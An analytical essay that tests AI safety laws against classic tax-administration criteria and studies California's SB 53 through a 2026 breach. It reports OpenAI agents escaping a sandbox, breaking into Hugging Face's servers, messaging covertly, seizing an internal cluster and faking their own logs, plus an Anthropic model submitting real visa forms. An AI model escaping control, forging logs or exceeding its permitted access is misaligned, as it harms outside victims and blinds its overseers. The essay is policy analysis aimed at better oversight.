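# Administrative feasibility as a test for AI safety proposals

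## The three criteria and where they come from

Administrative feasibility is whether an agency with realistic staff, powers and information can carry out a rule as written. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments now write laws about how companies may build, test and release AI systems. If a law requires a system to be safe, someone has to check that it is. The checker needs to know which companies the law covers, get evidence about the system that does not come only from its maker, and be able to prove when a company has broken the rule. If one of these is missing, even a law with an excellent aim can change nothing.

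Tax collectors have faced the same difficulty for centuries, because most people would rather not pay and know far more about their own affairs than the collector does. Writers on taxation therefore learned to ask whether a tax would work in practice as well as whether it was fair. Three of their tests also apply to AI rules: certainty, economy of collection and ease of enforcement.

### Smith's maxims and George's canons

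In Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith set down four maxims for judging any tax. People should pay in proportion to their revenue, which Smith called equality. The amount, time and manner of payment should be clear to the payer and everyone else (certainty). Payment should fall due when the payer is likely to have the money (convenience). The tax should take as little as possible from people beyond what reaches the treasury (economy).

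Smith thought a little uncertainty in a tax was worse than a good deal of inequality, because uncertainty invites corruption. When the amount owed is open to argument, a collector can threaten to raise it and then take a bribe to leave it alone. A vague safety standard would give an official the same power over an AI company. It could also help a rich company, which could argue about a vague word for longer than a small agency could.

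Smith's maxim on economy also covers enforcement, for which he had no separate maxim. He wrote that a tax can cost people more than it yields because the officers' salaries use up the proceeds, because it discourages trade, because the penalties ruin people who try to evade it and fail, or because inspections are themselves a burden. He included smuggling under the same maxim, since a badly designed tax tempts people to smuggle and the state then has to punish them more harshly as the temptation grows.

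A century later the American political economist Henry George revised the list in *The Proposition Tried by the Canons of Taxation*, a chapter of *Progress and Poverty* (1879). George wanted taxes to burden production as little as possible, to be easy and cheap to collect, to be certain, and to bear equally on everyone. Smith's worry about certainty had centred on the collector, and George added the payer, who should have the least possible "temptation to law-breaking and evasion". The American taxes of the day encouraged evasion. Whisky and tobacco duties led to fraud, importers undervalued their goods at the Custom House, and nobody could get an honest valuation of personal property. A New York commission that studied the problem proposed to scrap most taxes other than those on real estate and charge each person according to the rental value of the premises they occupied, which an assessor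 could at least estimate.

As a remedy, George campaigned for a single tax on the value of land, arguing that land "cannot be hidden or carried off". This argument is only half right, because an assessor can easily see that a field exists but must estimate what it would fetch without its buildings. George conceded that assessors often valued land unequally, though he blamed the habit of taxing improvements along with it. Similarly, an inspector can confirm that a company has a certain AI model far more easily than they can determine how dangerous it is.

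The three criteria need working definitions for AI rules. A rule has *certainty* when the firm and the official, working separately, reach the same answer on whether it applies and what it requires. It has *economy of collection* when its cost to the agency and firms is small relative to the verified information or compliance it yields. It has *ease of enforcement* when someone other than the violator can detect and prove a breach. Ease of enforcement brings together Smith's points about smuggling and George's about hiding under a separate criterion. The test omits equality because equality concerns who ought to bear a burden, and an unfair rule may be easy to administer. Smith's convenience and George's concern for production matter less here, though a rule that people can dodge by changing what they produce has a problem, as the window tax clearly shows.

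### Hearths and windows

In 1662 Charles II imposed a tax of two shillings on every hearth and stove in England and Wales. To count them, the collectors, known as chimney-men, had to go through each house room by room. Householders hated these visits, which Smith blamed for the tax's bad reputation. The government abolished the tax soon after the Revolution of 1688. A window tax followed in 1696, and an assessor could count most windows from the street.

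Parliament wanted to tax people according to their wealth, but it could not see wealth, so it taxed hearths and windows instead. Each was a proxy, something easy to measure that a rule uses in place of what its makers care about. Windows were easy to see and count but only loosely connected to wealth. Smith pointed out that a country house renting for £10 might have more windows than a London house renting for £500.

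People also changed their houses. *The Window Tax* (Oates and Schwab, 2015) measures how much, using local tax records from 1747 to 1757 on 496 homes, most of them in the market town of Ludlow. The tax then rose in steps. The owner of a house with nine windows or fewer paid nothing for them. The owner of a house with ten to fourteen paid sixpence for every window, including the first nine, so the tenth window cost five shillings a year, when average annual income was a little under £20. Higher rates began at fifteen and twenty windows.

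Of the homes sampled, 18.8 percent had nine windows, while 4.2 percent had eight and 4.2 percent had ten. If owners had ignored the tax, the three numbers of windows should have been about equally common. Homes also clustered below the next step in the tax, with 17.7 percent having fourteen windows and only 1.6 percent having fifteen. In 1761 Parliament extended the tax to houses with eight or nine windows. In a sample of 170 houses from the following years, 27.4 percent had exactly seven windows, against 3.0 percent in the earlier sample. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the later houses were in Wiltshire and Hampshire and the earlier ones mostly in Shropshire. But the later sample also has clusters at eleven and nineteen windows, where the new schedule had its other steps, and local taste in architecture is unlikely to explain that.

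Some of this was plain evasion. Owners boarded up windows until the assessor had gone, or put a few sacks of grain in a living room and called it a store. In 1747 Parliament introduced a fine of twenty shillings for each window that an owner reopened without notice, and evasion apparently fell a good deal. The fine didn't apply to owners who built with nine windows in the first place, since they had broken no law. George described a similar case in Egypt, where a tax on date trees led farmers to cut the trees down, while a tax twice as heavy on the land had no such effect.

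Avoiding the window tax caused substantial losses. Oates and Schwab simulated 1,000 households to estimate the excess burden, meaning the loss people suffer beyond the tax they pay. It came to 13.4 percent of the revenue across all households, and 62 percent of the tax paid by those who had stopped just below a tax threshold. A household that stopped at nine windows paid no window tax but still had less light. The model is rough, and Oates and Schwab had no outside evidence for its key assumption about how strongly people respond to the price of a window, but the direction of the result is hard to doubt.

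Even counting the windows was harder than it sounds. In 1848 a Cambridge professor paid tax on a hole in the wall of a coal cellar, and a man in Westminster paid for a trapdoor. If a brick fell out of a wall and the hole let in light, it could count as a window, and if the house was already at the edge of a tax band, this could raise the charge on every other window. As late as 1850 people were still asking the Chancellor of the Exchequer what counted as a window. Smith had thought that taxes of this kind offended badly against equality and hardly at all against his other maxims. Perhaps he never saw a dispute like these, which came seventy years later, but he was too lenient about the tax's certainty.

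AI law also relies on proxies, much as the window tax used windows as a proxy for wealth. The best known is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a company uses to train a model. The history of the window tax suggests asking separately whether an outsider can count such a measure and whether a company can change the count without changing the danger.

### What other people's records can prove

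Officials can't see income from the outside, so for a long time the state mostly had to rely on self-report, which is information that the person or firm under the rule supplies about itself. Modern tax systems rely heavily on third-party information instead, which is information held by someone else, such as an employer's record of wages. These records allow verification, which means checking a claim against evidence that the claimant does not control.

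An experiment in Denmark shows how much difference this makes. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes how Henrik Kleven and four co-authors studied a random sample of 42,784 taxpayers. The researchers split the sample at random into two groups. Tax officials audited the 2007 returns of everyone in one group, without warning, and audited nobody in the other. The next year the researchers drew new random subgroups from both groups and told people in advance that their chance of an audit was 0%, 50% or 100%.

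The audits found cheating rates of between 0.2 and 0.9 percent on income that a third party had also reported, depending on the type of income, compared with roughly 37 percent on income that only the taxpayer reported. This self-reported income made up about 5 percent of income in the sample but 87 percent of detected evasion. Kleven and colleagues concluded that Danes pay their taxes mainly because the system makes cheating hard, and much less because of moral reluctance to cheat.

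The US figures look much the same. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), in *Federal Tax Compliance Research* (2023), sorted personal income by how visible it was to the tax office:

| Type of income | Share misreported |
|---|---|
| Substantial third-party reporting, and the payer also withholds the tax | 1 percent |
| Substantial third-party reporting, no withholding | 6 percent |
| Little or no third-party reporting, such as the income of many sole proprietors | 55 percent |

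The IRS projected that individuals underpaid $381 billion in tax for 2022 by understating what they owed, and $179 billion of that came from income with little or no outside reporting, according to *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022* by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget.

The US percentages come from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, with a statistical correction for cheating that the auditors missed, and the IRS publishes no standard errors for them. Barry Johnson reported in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the update due in the fall of 2025 had still not appeared. A more serious limit is that the Danish experimenters randomised audits and warnings but not who had an employer reporting on them, and people who choose to work for themselves may differ from employees in other ways, including honesty. But it would take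 a very large difference in honesty to turn less than 1 percent into 37 percent, so most of the gap probably comes from what the tax office can see.

Two other results from Denmark bear on AI rules. Where no outside records of income existed, people who had been audited reported more of it the following year, and a warning letter alone also increased reporting. Audits did little against legal avoidance. Many Danes earned just up to the point where the tax on an extra krone jumped from 49 to 62 percent, much as people in Ludlow stopped at nine windows, and auditors found that the great majority were not evading tax.

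A regulator of AI companies therefore needs to ask early who else holds a record. A cloud provider's bill, for example, is third-party information about how much computing a customer bought. But there may be no outside record of what a company's staff saw in an internal test.

### Five instruments

Most AI safety proposals use one or more of five instruments. The instruments differ in what a company must do, and even more in what an agency must find out.

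| Instrument | What the company must do | What the agency must find out to catch a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Tell the agency after something has gone wrong | That the event happened and the company knew of it |
| Register | Enter itself or its product on an official list, with basic facts | Who belongs on the list and is missing from it |
| Audit | Let someone examine its records or systems against a standard | Whether the examiner saw enough and judged it honestly |
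| Licence | Get permission before it acts, for instance before it releases a model | Whether the product meets the standard before the public has used it |
| Ban | Refrain from the act altogether | Whether anyone is doing it in secret |

The demands on the agency grow roughly from top to bottom. An incident tends to leave evidence, such as victims and press reports, whereas a company that defies a ban has every reason to hide it. But much depends on the act in question. A ban on a kind of advertising, for example, is easy to police because advertisements have to be seen to work.

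"Audit" is the most ambiguous of these words. The Danish auditors were officials with legal powers over the people they examined. In AI policy, an auditor is often a private firm chosen and paid by the company it examines, so the evidence from Denmark does not automatically apply.

### Ways for a rule to fail

A rule can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with administration. It may target the wrong thing. Even if collected perfectly, the window tax would have charged some poor country families more than rich Londoners. A rule may also lack political support, so that ministers tell a capable agency to stop enforcing it, or the legislature repeals it once an industry complains. A lack of money for staff can be either an administrative or a political failure. If a rule needs a thousand specialists and no government is ever likely to hire them, the failure is administrative, because the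 test assumes realistic staffing. If it needs twenty and the legislature refuses to pay for them, the failure is political.

Administrative failures come in two kinds, with different remedies. A *drafting fault* is one that better wording, powers or staff would cure. The quarrel over coal cellars came from a drafting fault, since Parliament could have defined a window at any time in 155 years. An *inherent fault* remains however well the law is written, because the rule depends on a fact nobody can currently observe. A tax on how much pleasure people take in their houses would have an inherent fault. The hearth tax had no inherent fault, since any collector could count hearths, but it still failed badly because the counting caused ill will.

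The words "at present" matter because states have made things observable that once were not, as they did when they built systems for withholding tax from wages. Calling a fault inherent is therefore a claim about today's science and institutions, and it can go out of date. Opponents of a law will call its faults inherent too readily, while its supporters will be tempted to blame every difficulty on wording. A reasonable way to decide between them is to ask what evidence would convince a court that a company had broken the rule. If someone can describe that evidence and it could be gathered with the right powers, the fault lies in the drafting.

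### Has AI policy neglected the question?

Some writers on AI regulation have already considered feasibility. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), by Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues, examines whether four popular proposals (disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing) are technically and institutionally feasible. It argues that computer scientists propose remedies that may be unlawful or unworkable, while lawyers propose rules that may be technically impossible. It also argues that a proposal often does not match the harm that prompted it, and that its goals start to conflict once someone writes it out in detail. The paper recommends settling what a rule is for, and whether anyone can administer it, before passing it.

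That work covers wrong aims and conflicts of values as well as administration, so it is broader than the three criteria. It is also mostly a forecast, because few AI laws were in operation when Guha and colleagues wrote it. They had little chance to see which of the difficulties they expected would make a law unworkable and which an agency could manage.

Gabriel Stanovsky and colleagues made a narrower criticism in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025). A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for measuring what an AI system can do, and many regulatory plans assume that good results on the right benchmarks can show that a system is safe, much as crash tests do for cars. Stanovsky and colleagues argued that crash tests work because engineers have a causal theory from which they can infer, for example, that a car that protects its passengers at one speed will also protect them at lower speeds. They said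 no such theory connects a deep learning model's answers on a test to its behaviour in situations the test left out. They proposed that regulators accept this limit, require human oversight where the stakes are high, and elsewhere concentrate on telling people about the risks.

If this argument is right, a rule that requires proof of safety is inherently flawed. But the argument may set too high a standard. A causal theory is not always necessary, since regulators approve some medicines based on randomised trials even though nobody fully understands how the medicines work. Drug trials do, however, use patients who resemble future patients. AI testing is weakest on this point, because users keep putting models to uses that no tester thought of. The argument also doesn't rule out weaker rules. An agency can check whether a company ran a named test and published the true result, even if the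 result proves little about safety.

So the charge of neglect does not hold for the scholarship, though it may still hold for legislatures. Checking that requires looking at the laws they have written.

### Where the comparison with tax breaks down

Denmark's tax office could draw a random sample of more than 40,000 people and use it to estimate how much everyone else was hiding. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, which AI laws often call frontier developers, are far too few for this method. Their small number is partly an advantage, because an agency might well manage to examine all of them, which would be impossible with taxpayers. But the agency would have no large population from which to learn how much cheating is normal.

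Tax law also defines what a person owes, and an auditor with all the papers can usually work out the right amount. But an examiner with full access to an AI company's files may still not know whether its model is safe.

The largest difference concerns economy of collection. A tax brings in money to compare with the cost of raising it. The IRS (2024) projected that Americans had failed to pay $696 billion of their 2022 taxes on time, and estimated that each extra percentage point of voluntary compliance would bring in about $46 billion. Congress can compare that figure with the price of more auditors. A safety rule has no revenue to compare with its cost. Its best result is that a disaster does not happen, and a year without a disaster looks the same whether or not the rule prevented one. The working definition therefore compares cost with verified information or compliance, which an agency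 can count. This is a weaker test than Smith's, and a rule could pass it by cheaply collecting accurate information that nobody needs.

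## California's incident reporting law and the Hugging Face breach

Incident reporting is the easiest instrument for a regulator to administer. California's law requiring AI developers to file incident reports took effect on 1 January 2026. Its first serious test came that July, when OpenAI models escaped from an internal experiment and broke into another company's computers. State officials decided that the event fell below the threshold for a report.

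### Who must report what

The law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53 for short. It applies to frontier developers, which it identifies by the computing power they used in training, and it treats a developer as "large" if its revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. The term covers four kinds of event:

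| Category | What happens | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out without permission | Death or bodily injury results |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk comes true | Harm results |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury results |
| Deception | A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

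Weights are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves, so anyone who copies them has copied the model. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

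A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report to the office needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may add to the report later. Members of the public can also report incidents through a confidential portal linked from the office's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

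These reports are exempt from California's public records law, although the office and the attorney general may share them with the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. Each year the office must give the Legislature and the governor an anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's schedule, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If it lists no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether any occurred but went unreported.

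A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Even for the smallest company that counts as large, each penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have the same duty to report, but the penalty does not apply to them.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), note that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same terms as California's law. Any fault in California's definition is therefore also present in the other two. The reporting deadline can differ, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives New York's as 72 hours.

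According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an amendment added the conditions about death and injury. Because of them, if a foreign spy agency copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would have no duty to report the theft until someone was killed or injured. The Act's whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition, which also covers thefts of weights that cause property damage.

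The injury categories do rather well on certainty, because a company and an official can usually agree on whether someone has died. Their weakness, as Arnold and Llerena point out, is that if companies report only massive damage or loss of life, the government learns little that it did not already know. The deception category is the only one of the four that can bring in a warning before anyone has been harmed, and whether the July breach was reportable depended on it.

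### What happened in July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off their usual safety filters and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no general internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers, mostly to find the answers to the test. No human had told them to break in. The models obtained limited private data, and nobody was injured.

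Under the law, what people knew and when they knew it matters more than how the models carried out the breach. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent (a model acting on its own over many steps) using the internet, which it should not have been able to do, and posting on an improvised message board where agents left notes for each other. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, but the leaders handling it did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems and announced it on 16 July. An alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and the company connected the attack to its own tests on 20 July and published this finding the next day.

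If the breach was reportable, OpenAI had 15 days to report it after "discovering" the incident, but the Act doesn't define discovery or specify whose knowledge counts. If the team's observations in late May were enough, the deadline passed in mid-June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If the period began on 5 July, it ended on 20 July, the day OpenAI worked out what had happened. If it began on 20 July, OpenAI had until 4 August. Lawyers for the company and the state could each defend a different date.

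### The deception category, condition by condition

Nobody died or was injured in the breach, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so deception is the only category that could apply. An event must meet all four conditions to fall into that category.

| Condition | Fact it needs | Who holds the fact | Could OpenAI know it by 4 August? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | Whether the agents misled OpenAI as well as breaking its rules | OpenAI, in its logs and the models' written reasoning | Probably, if it looked |
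| Used to subvert controls or monitoring | What the deception was for | OpenAI, in the same records | The escape, yes; its link to deception, perhaps |
| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | What the test was meant to bring out | OpenAI, which ran the test | Yes, from the start |
| Demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | How much likelier a disaster now is | Nobody | No |

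When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, they thought the models might simply have used every means available to finish a task, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the models had tried to hide what they did. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, an investigation published at the end of August by the AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Reuters reported in a headline, listed in Tech Policy Press' *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), that the agents "tried to cover tracks". Faking a log that the developer relies on seems a fair example of a deceptive technique, whether or not software has intentions. OpenAI had the logs all along and might have found the forgeries within 15 days, but only by looking for them. It did not publish its full account until 26 August, 37 days after it had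 linked its models to the attack.

The models defeated OpenAI's controls, as OpenAI has said, but the statute requires them to have done so through deception. They got out largely by exploiting software flaws, which can defeat a control without deceiving anyone. The faked logs fit the requirement better, because developers use logs to monitor their models. Whether the breach meets the requirement could therefore depend on which of many thousands of actions an official examined.

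The evaluation condition has already produced opposite readings. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the condition for reporting was arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking on a set task in a controlled environment, not an attack on a real company. Their reading is closer to the text, which excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior". Neither account mentions that, by OpenAI's timeline, the message board first appeared on 12 May in a training run. Training a model is different from evaluating it, so the exclusion may not apply to the earliest events.

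The facts in this case are easy to establish. OpenAI knew the purpose of its test before the test began, and a published paper describes the benchmark it used. The disagreement is about what the law's words mean, and clearer drafting would end it. The present wording also gives companies a reason to describe their tests as broadly as possible, since describing a test as "designed to elicit any unsafe behaviour" would excuse nearly everything.

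Arnold and Llerena considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy, because the breach caused little financial harm and no injuries, far short of the mass casualties in the definition. The breach arguably did satisfy it, since it involved two of the three routes to catastrophe named in the Act, an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". But someone must still judge that the behaviour demonstrates a material increase in a risk that is, by definition, already foreseeable and material, and the Act provides no baseline for that judgment. If the models could have done the same thing in June, the July attack may have revealed the risk without increasing it, and neither logs nor a longer deadline would settle the question.

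When a law joins conditions like these with "and", a company has to report only if all of them are met. Suppose a company thinks each of the four is 70 percent likely to be met, and that they are independent. The chance that all four are met is then 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. The company can therefore conclude in good faith that it probably has nothing to report, even though it thinks each condition is more likely met than not. For an even chance that all four are met, it would need to be about 84 percent sure of each. If any one condition were enough, the chance that it had to report would be about 99 percent.

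These figures are invented, and real conditions are not independent. A model that subverts its monitoring has probably deceived somebody, so the true chance of meeting every condition would be higher than 0.24, though never higher than the chance of meeting the least likely one. Replacing every "and" with "or" would not be sensible either, because an office would then receive reports of any model that lied to its developer. Still, the example shows that a definition can look reasonable phrase by phrase and cover very few incidents.

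### What the state said

A California Assembly committee held a hearing on the breach on 10 August. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The committee's chair, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was no secret that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed.

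Snow gave this view 16 days before OpenAI published its full report and METR and Redwood Research published theirs, so the evidence about faked logs was not yet public. Snow's conclusion may still be right, because the incident might not have met the law's risk condition even with that evidence. But an incident reporting system should bring out the details of an incident, and here the details needed to decide whether OpenAI had to report came out because OpenAI chose to publish them and let investigators in.

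The office defended the law in a statement to Mission Local, saying that SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. This is right in general, because AI companies suffer stolen passwords and phishing emails like everyone else, and a disaster agency has no use for reports of most of them. The defense is weaker for the July breach, in which a company's own models attacked an outsider with no human directing them. OpenAI (2026) called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" in its first statement. If the law is meant to warn the state about dangerous models, a threshold that excludes this breach along with phishing emails is too high.

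The governor's office also replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", which is only partly true. The Act requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes each year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, and only the Legislature can adopt any of the changes. Before the law took effect, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticized it on the grounds that it "lacks updateability".

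### Proposals to widen reporting

Arnold and Llerena would start by making loss of control, deception and the theft of weights reportable even when no harm follows. They would also have companies report events likely to change the government's view of risk: unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. An agency with rulemaking power would fill in the details and revise them as people learned more. It would also have power to investigate, because it could not tell from a date and a short statement how strong the sandbox was or how long OpenAI took to notice.

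They pair this with ways to reduce the burden of reporting. A company in the middle of an emergency could send a brief notice and explain later. It could report less urgent events in periodic batches, and the state could let companies combine and anonymise some reports so that none suffers for looking hard for problems. They would also set a minimum standard for risk assessments, since a company that must report only what its assessments turn up has a reason to assess less. They also want the state to share what it learns with federal agencies and allied governments that can act on it.

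Most of this seems sound, but "unexpected" is imprecise. Researchers who study new models expect to be surprised, and a company could say after almost any event that its staff had thought of the possibility. If an agency wrote rules listing particular events, the proposal would do much better on certainty than it does as a general principle.

OpenAI has suggested a narrower test. It did not support SB 53 until the governor had signed it, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and expose its confidential information. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks 18 days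 before OpenAI's request.

One large administrative advantage of this test is that there is a victim that may have its own records of the incident. Hugging Face had records of the intrusion that OpenAI did not control, and they were good enough for Hugging Face to announce the attack before OpenAI understood its own part in it. But the test leaves out dangerous events with no outside victim. On 19 July the agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters, which might not count under OpenAI's wording.

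One objection is that OpenAI would gain from burdening its rivals. Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026), quotes the head of an AI software company who fears that the cost of staff and monitoring would create a regulatory "moat". That worry is reasonable for monitoring throughout training but much weaker for reporting alone, because a few paragraphs take little work to write and the law already leaves out companies that train smaller models.

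Leaving those companies out creates a different gap. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), J. Nathan Matias and Baobao Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that freely available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from computer to computer. SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about models below its threshold, and there may be no developer watching what a downloaded model does. Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting to cover such cases.

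Joseph Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the White House's AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force also put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a process, according to Hoefer. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, advised California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. On 18 November the state published recommendations that include wider incident reporting, as announced in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations did not change the law, whose definition of an incident still did not cover what OpenAI's models had done.

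### Lessons from aircraft and medical devices

Two much older American systems show what happens when a government asks for reports of failures and near misses. The aviation system has the more encouraging record.

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting programme the following year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over receiving the reports.

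The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA's analysts remove identifying details before sharing anything, and send out alerts about hazards. FAA rules bar the agency from using a report to punish anyone, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it may still record the violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension for a person who filed a report within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and has no other violation on record from the past five years. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence.

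Pilots therefore report partly to protect themselves. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports in a typical recent year and has received more than two million since it began. It is good at discovering hazards, but NASA warns against using the reports to estimate how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to report.

Under SB 53, a developer that reports an incident gives officials an account of its own failure and gets no protection in return. California could offer a limited waiver, but it would not work quite as it does for pilots. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, whereas an "anonymous" report about an unreleased model from one of a handful of developers would not stay anonymous for long. A waiver would also be worth little, because the penalty is at most $1 million and developers probably worry more about lawsuits and bad publicity, which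 a state agency can't waive.

Near misses in AI do happen and can be instructive. Hoefer describes an Anthropic test in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over two months. The State Department processed none of them. Anthropic itself told the government, although it is hard to see which of SB 53's categories would have required it to.

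Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, including a fire in flight or a collision in the air. The rule lists events that people can see, so an operator can report a fire without first deciding whether it demonstrates a materially increased risk of disaster. Investigators work out afterwards what it meant. An AI law could likewise list events such as a model reaching a network that its developer had closed to it, or entering someone else's computer without permission.

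A large number of reports does not show that a reporting system works, and medical devices are an example. Manufacturers must generally tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it recurred, even if no one was hurt. Some urgent cases must be reported within five working days. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year.

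Many events still go unreported. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found that fewer than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that the more serious a problem was, the less likely anyone was to report it. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals and nursing homes to report too. In a 2025 *BMJ* paper, Alexander Everhart and colleagues studied over four million manufacturers' reports from 2019 to 2022. Companies had filed about 71 percent of them within 30 days of learning of the event, and about 9 percent after more than six months. The study could not measure how many events were never reported.

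Incentives explain much of this. A manufacturer that reports a device failure may face a recall or a lawsuit, although a report is not an admission under the rules that the device was at fault. A hospital that reports one may have to reveal a mistake by its own staff. AI developers are in a similar position, except that a patient, a doctor and a hospital may all know about a failed device, while only the developer's employees may know about a model that misbehaved in a test.

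The device rules also show that some of SB 53's gaps are avoidable. Their 30-day deadline runs from the moment any employee of the manufacturer becomes aware of a reportable event, so a company cannot wait for its leaders to understand what a junior team has seen. Under a similar rule, the observations of late May could have started OpenAI's deadline.

The rule about device malfunctions is a harder case for critics of SB 53, because it also depends on a prediction. The maker of a faulty pump has to judge whether the fault would be likely to hurt someone if it happened again. That judgment is uncertain, but it concerns the same fault in the same kind of device, and the maker often has years of failure records to use. SB 53's condition is whether a model's behaviour increases catastrophic risk. There is almost no evidence on which to base that prediction, because the disaster in question has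 never happened and the models are constantly changing.

### How the law does on the three criteria

The three categories that depend on harm mostly pass the test of certainty, but the deception category fails. Some of the Act's faults are in its drafting. KQED and two legal specialists read the evaluation clause in opposite ways, and the Act gives one term two definitions and does not make clear when a company counts as having discovered an incident. The risk condition has an inherent fault, because no wording could make an increase in catastrophic risk observable at present. But the law does not need this condition, so a legislature could remove the problem by redrafting the law to delete it and make an unauthorised break-in reportable whatever it shows about future risk.

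The economy of a reporting rule depends on the information it produces as well as the work it requires. SB 53 requires little work, with four items per incident and no audit. But the best-known AI incident of the year produced no required report, and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, government testers, companies that had been hacked and AI companies that chose to disclose them. A broader rule would cost more, mainly because it would need staff who can understand the reports, as NASA's analysts do. With so few developers, the number of serious reports should be manageable, provided that companies send the minor ones in batches. OpenAI found that unauthorised messages between agents became more frequent over a training run, and a separate report on each would overwhelm any office.

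Enforcement is the weakest point. To win a penalty, the attorney general would have to prove that all four conditions of the deception category were met, mostly with evidence that the company holds. The Act gives the Office of Emergency Services no power of its own to demand logs or question staff. When there is a victim, outsiders can supply some evidence, but Hugging Face's records could show only that an AI agent had broken in, not what the agent had hidden from OpenAI.

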